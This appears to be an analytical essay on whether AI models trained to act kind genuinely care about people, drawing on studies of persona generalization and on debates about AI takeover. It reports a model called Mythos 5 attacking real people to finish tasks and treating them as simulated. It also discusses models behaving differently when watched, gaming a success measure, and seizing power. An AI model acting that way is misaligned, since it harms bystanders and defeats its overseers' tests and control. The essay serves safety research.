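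Another commenter argued that copying a behaviour in enough depth copies the motives too. When engineers train one neural network to reproduce what another does, the second usually picks up as much of the first as the training implies and its capacity allows. Anyone who expects the words to transfer without the motives therefore needs to explain why. The post's author had offered two reasons, kinship and shared brain structure. Kinship is the weaker reason because, as a commenter pointed out, people in hunter-gatherer bands cooperated even though most members weren't close relatives.

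There is some experimental support for the idea that imitation can change more than how a model talks. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026), researchers trained some models to react as an ordinary person who felt worthless would when talking to a counsellor, and others to react as one who felt worthy. On unrelated tasks, the "worthless" models were about 7 to 15 percentage points less likely to state a need of their own. However, these beliefs were about the self, and training models to react as someone unlovable, the belief that had most to do with other people, had no clear effect on their behaviour. The researchers also did not test whether training a model to sound concerned makes it give anything up for someone.

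*The Pain Axis* (2026), which examined 25 models for a pattern of internal activity associated with pain, is less encouraging. In one version of the test, harm directed at the model, such as gaslighting, scored +0.46, while the suffering of the person it was talking to scored −0.52, about the same as neutral text (−0.48). People feel some distress when a friend is distressed, but these models showed nothing comparable on this measure. However, a good doctor can look after patients without sharing their pain, and a measure that detects harm to the model may miss concern for others.

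The doctor's bargain in the story also suggests a better test than asking models to divide imaginary dollars, since they give up nothing by sharing them. In the incidents of 2026, sparing a stranger meant giving up a way to finish the task, and Mythos 5 mostly didn't give it up. The actor argument predicts this, but it doesn't so easily explain why Claude Opus 5.5, which developers also trained to play a kind assistant, made no attacks in the same tests, unless that model had noticed it was being watched.

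### How far a persona spreads

Several commenters hoped that a kind persona would stay kind in new situations, because personality traits tend to show up everywhere. They had in mind emergent misalignment, the finding that models trained to write insecure code may start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues' explanation is that training makes the model more like the sort of character who would write such code unprompted, including that character's malice. When a user has asked for insecure code, writing it isn't a sign of malice, and training on the same code doesn't have this effect. By the same reasoning, training a model on kind replies should make it more like someone who is kind in general.

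In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) measured how far two bad traits spread from one subject to others. They trained five open models to give unsafe answers in one area, such as medicine, then asked them about others, such as home repairs. The more often a model gave unsafe medical advice, the more often it gave unsafe advice about repairs, and on a suitable scale the results for all five lay close to one line (R² = 0.97). Flattery spread almost completely, so a model that flattered users about legal questions flattered them about as often on other subjects.

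Unsafe advice spread less, and the researchers could limit it further. When they adjusted only the last three layers of a model (the final stages of its calculation), it could learn to give bad medical advice with much less effect on its other answers. Developers can therefore keep a trait largely within the area where they train it. If kindness spreads the way unsafe advice does, a model could learn to be kind in conversation and be only slightly kinder when running a business or searching a network. The experiment can't show how kindness itself would spread, and all of its test areas involved giving advice, which makes them similar to the medical training.

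### A narrow target

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that even a real preference for human welfare would probably not save us. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a companion page to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they suppose that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than people, has acquired millions of preferences, including a slight one for "free people getting what they want". It might then spend a millionth or a billionth of its resources on us, and even that small share sounds like plenty.

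They give two reasons for doubt. First, preferences interfere with one another. People who love nature would probably, if they could, rid it of parasites that eat their hosts alive, and an AI that liked having humans around might want to change us for similar reasons. Second, the wish can be read in many ways. An AI could grant every wish without safeguards until somebody wished for the end of humanity. It could hold us to the values of the 2020s forever, or count nearly all animals as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. They offer these as illustrations, not forecasts, and conclude that caring about people in the right way is "a small, narrow target".

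Human donors often miss that target, usually without disaster. A donor who wrongly thinks Samira is an orphan may want to find her a new family, but the donor has only $20 to spend, and her parents can object. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an AI so powerful that objections couldn't stop it. Their argument is therefore much weaker for an AI that a person can still correct or switch off.

Yudkowsky and Soares mention a way to make the target easier to hit. Developers could try to point an AI at humanity itself, and at whatever those particular creatures are trying to do, instead of listing everything people value. This would be *de re* concern, which can be about the right person while being wrong about her life, and can therefore be corrected. They think this might be possible in principle, but not with today's coarse training methods.

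Joe Carlsmith is less pessimistic in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote shortly before joining Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares often compare AI training to evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes and produced people who use contraception. Carlsmith replies that evolution couldn't have given our ancestors the goal of genetic fitness, because they had no such concept. A language model learns from human writing what helpfulness and honesty mean before anyone trains it to be an assistant, which makes those concepts more likely to shape its motives. He accepts that a model could also understand the concepts perfectly and not care about them, as seemed to happen when Mythos 5 correctly told researchers that its attack would harm a real person.

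Carlsmith also complains that some people treat each case of bad behaviour as evidence that AI is hard to make safe, but learn nothing from the many more cases in which it behaves well. The complaint is fair, though most of the good cases come from conversations in which the model gives up nothing by being kind.

His main reply is that an AI doesn't need perfect values if it isn't going to run the world. It needs to follow instructions safely and to reject certain actions, such as seizing power, whatever they might achieve. He compares this to photo-sorting software, which makes some mistakes no person would make but is still reliable enough to use. Similarly, a system could have rather strange motives and still refuse such actions reliably enough in the situations it actually meets.

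This is close to Adam Smith's view that conscience, not love, stops a man from harming people in China he would lose no sleep over. The replays of the 2026 incidents give some support to relying on restraint, since an explicit instruction not to attack worked far better on Mythos 5 than facts about the victim did. But restraint only keeps a model from harming Samira, and helping her still requires someone who wants her to be fed. Carlsmith himself calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AI systems that are smarter than people and have alien motives.

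### Very small amounts of kindness

Disagreeing with Soares, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that an AI would need very little kindness to spare humans. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that controlled all that light could keep the planet as sunny as it is now by leaving us a billionth. Christiano thinks people would devote far more than a millionth of their resources to protecting weaker creatures. Humans are the only example we have of highly intelligent minds, and they turned out at least slightly kind, so he finds it strange to be confident that AI systems will be a million times less kind. Developers also train these systems to imitate kind people and select them for seeming kind. He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

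Soares doubts that people are kind in the sense that matters. He thinks that if we met a young alien civilization, we would rather teach it about friendship than give it what it wanted. A commenter objected more simply that people spend something on protecting animals but vastly more on eating them. A slight preference for someone's welfare doesn't protect them from a stronger preference that conflicts with it. Christiano had set that case aside and asked only whether an AI with no particular reason to harm us would bother to spare us.

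The human evidence supports both sides. Students who knew a child only from a sheet of instructions gave up half their money for books, so reports can lead people to give strangers more than a millionth of their resources. But American officials sent less help to disaster victims when the Olympics were on television. If an AI system inherited ordinary human concern for distant strangers, that concern would be real but easily overridden.

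### Invented people

Researchers can look for AI counterparts to the mistakes people make about which strangers are real. People sometimes care about someone who doesn't exist, as Amina Arraf's readers did. A model could likewise spend a charity's money on a character in a forged appeal. The opposite mistake has been more worrying so far, because models have treated real strangers as part of a simulation. Few donors would decide that Samira was imaginary because it was convenient, but donors haven't been trained on many exercises with imaginary people, as models have.

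Researchers can test for either mistake by keeping a situation the same, changing only whether the person is real, and watching what the model does as well as what it says. They can also change the words around a person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) includes a scenario in which a babysitter shakes a crying baby doll until its battery dies. A model that judged this as harshly as shaking a baby would be reacting to the vocabulary. Researchers could also look inside a model for a pattern that distinguishes real people from characters, and check whether it changes when the model has something to gain. *The Pain Axis* suggests that framing matters inside models. When the same exchanges were presented as lines from a book, the gap between harm to the model and the other speaker's suffering shrank to about a fifth of its size.

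Testers often study one language model by having another play the user, but this invented person may not react as a real one would. In *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026), models played both sides of every conversation, and the simulated users responded only slightly to a flattering assistant. The researchers warn against taking this as evidence that a flattering assistant is safe for people.

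### Wrong proportions

Human giving barely rises with the number of people it would help. Some of the causes may not apply to language models. Boredom doesn't stop them from multiplying, and if compassion fades because people protect themselves from distress, that wouldn't happen in a system that feels no distress. But a model can also learn the pattern from what people wrote, and Raiyan's models gave less when three million people needed help than when one did.

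Another reason an assistant may get proportions wrong is that one person is talking to it and everyone else is absent. Suppose it writes a bulk email that saves the user ten minutes but takes one minute from each of twenty strangers. The net loss of ten minutes hardly matters once, but repeated a million times it adds up to about 19 years. Unlike a donor's bias towards the child in the photograph, which affects one donor's gifts, a model's bias affects every conversation in which it appears.

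Researchers can test for this by varying how many outsiders an action would harm, and how badly, while keeping the user's request the same. They would have to repeat the test for each model and with different wordings. In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how telling a model to answer as a particular kind of person changes its choices. The patterns they found predicted a model's answers to new questions, but often helped little in predicting another model's answers, or the same model's answers to a reworded prompt.

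### No feedback

Niehaus's giver never learns what effect his goats had, so he can believe whatever he likes about it. Similarly, an AI model can be trained to give replies that people rate highly, with no check on how those people are doing a month later. Spivak (2026), in *Who cares about a computation?*, gives an extreme example. A computer has to look after a patient, and its measure of success is detecting a heartbeat. It could meet that measure by installing a machine that plays the sound of a heartbeat while the patient dies. Someone who cared would realize that the sound was no longer evidence of the patient's condition and run to the bedside. For Spivak, caring about someone means continuing to respond to their actual condition when it departs from the goal or the measurement, and he thinks present computers can't do this.

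This restates the accuracy condition, and it suggests an experiment. Researchers could set up tasks in which the score indicates that a person is doing well, the person is actually getting worse, and the model can find this out with one easy check. A model that cared about the person would check, and would then give up the score. Models with tools can check more easily than most donors, who can't fly to Mali to see a child. A model can read the charity's accounts, write to the village and ask whether the pump still works. But it may not use its tools that way. Mythos 5 could have tested whether its targets were real and never did so systematically.

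Ratings cause particular trouble when help is unwelcome. *Does Claude care about others the same way humans do?* gives the example of taking a pet to the vet, which the animal experiences only as cruelty. Someone who cares will go anyway, but a system built only to look caring will not. However, people couldn't tell an AI that hurt them for reasons they couldn't understand from one that didn't care about them, and most would want to be able to stop either. Willingness to give unwelcome help is therefore a safe test of care only where the person, or somebody they trust, can later judge whether the help was worth it.

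The post's author also doubts that any experiment can cover the most important case, in which an AI could really take over. One commenter suggested giving AI agents a great deal of freedom inside an elaborate video game. Another objected that a general who is loyal when commanding one division may not be loyal when commanding the whole army. The first commenter replied that it would be a surprising coincidence if a caring persona worked perfectly until the moment an AI became able to seize power. The author agreed that some failures would probably show up earlier, but expected them to be harder to see in models that can tell when they are being tested.
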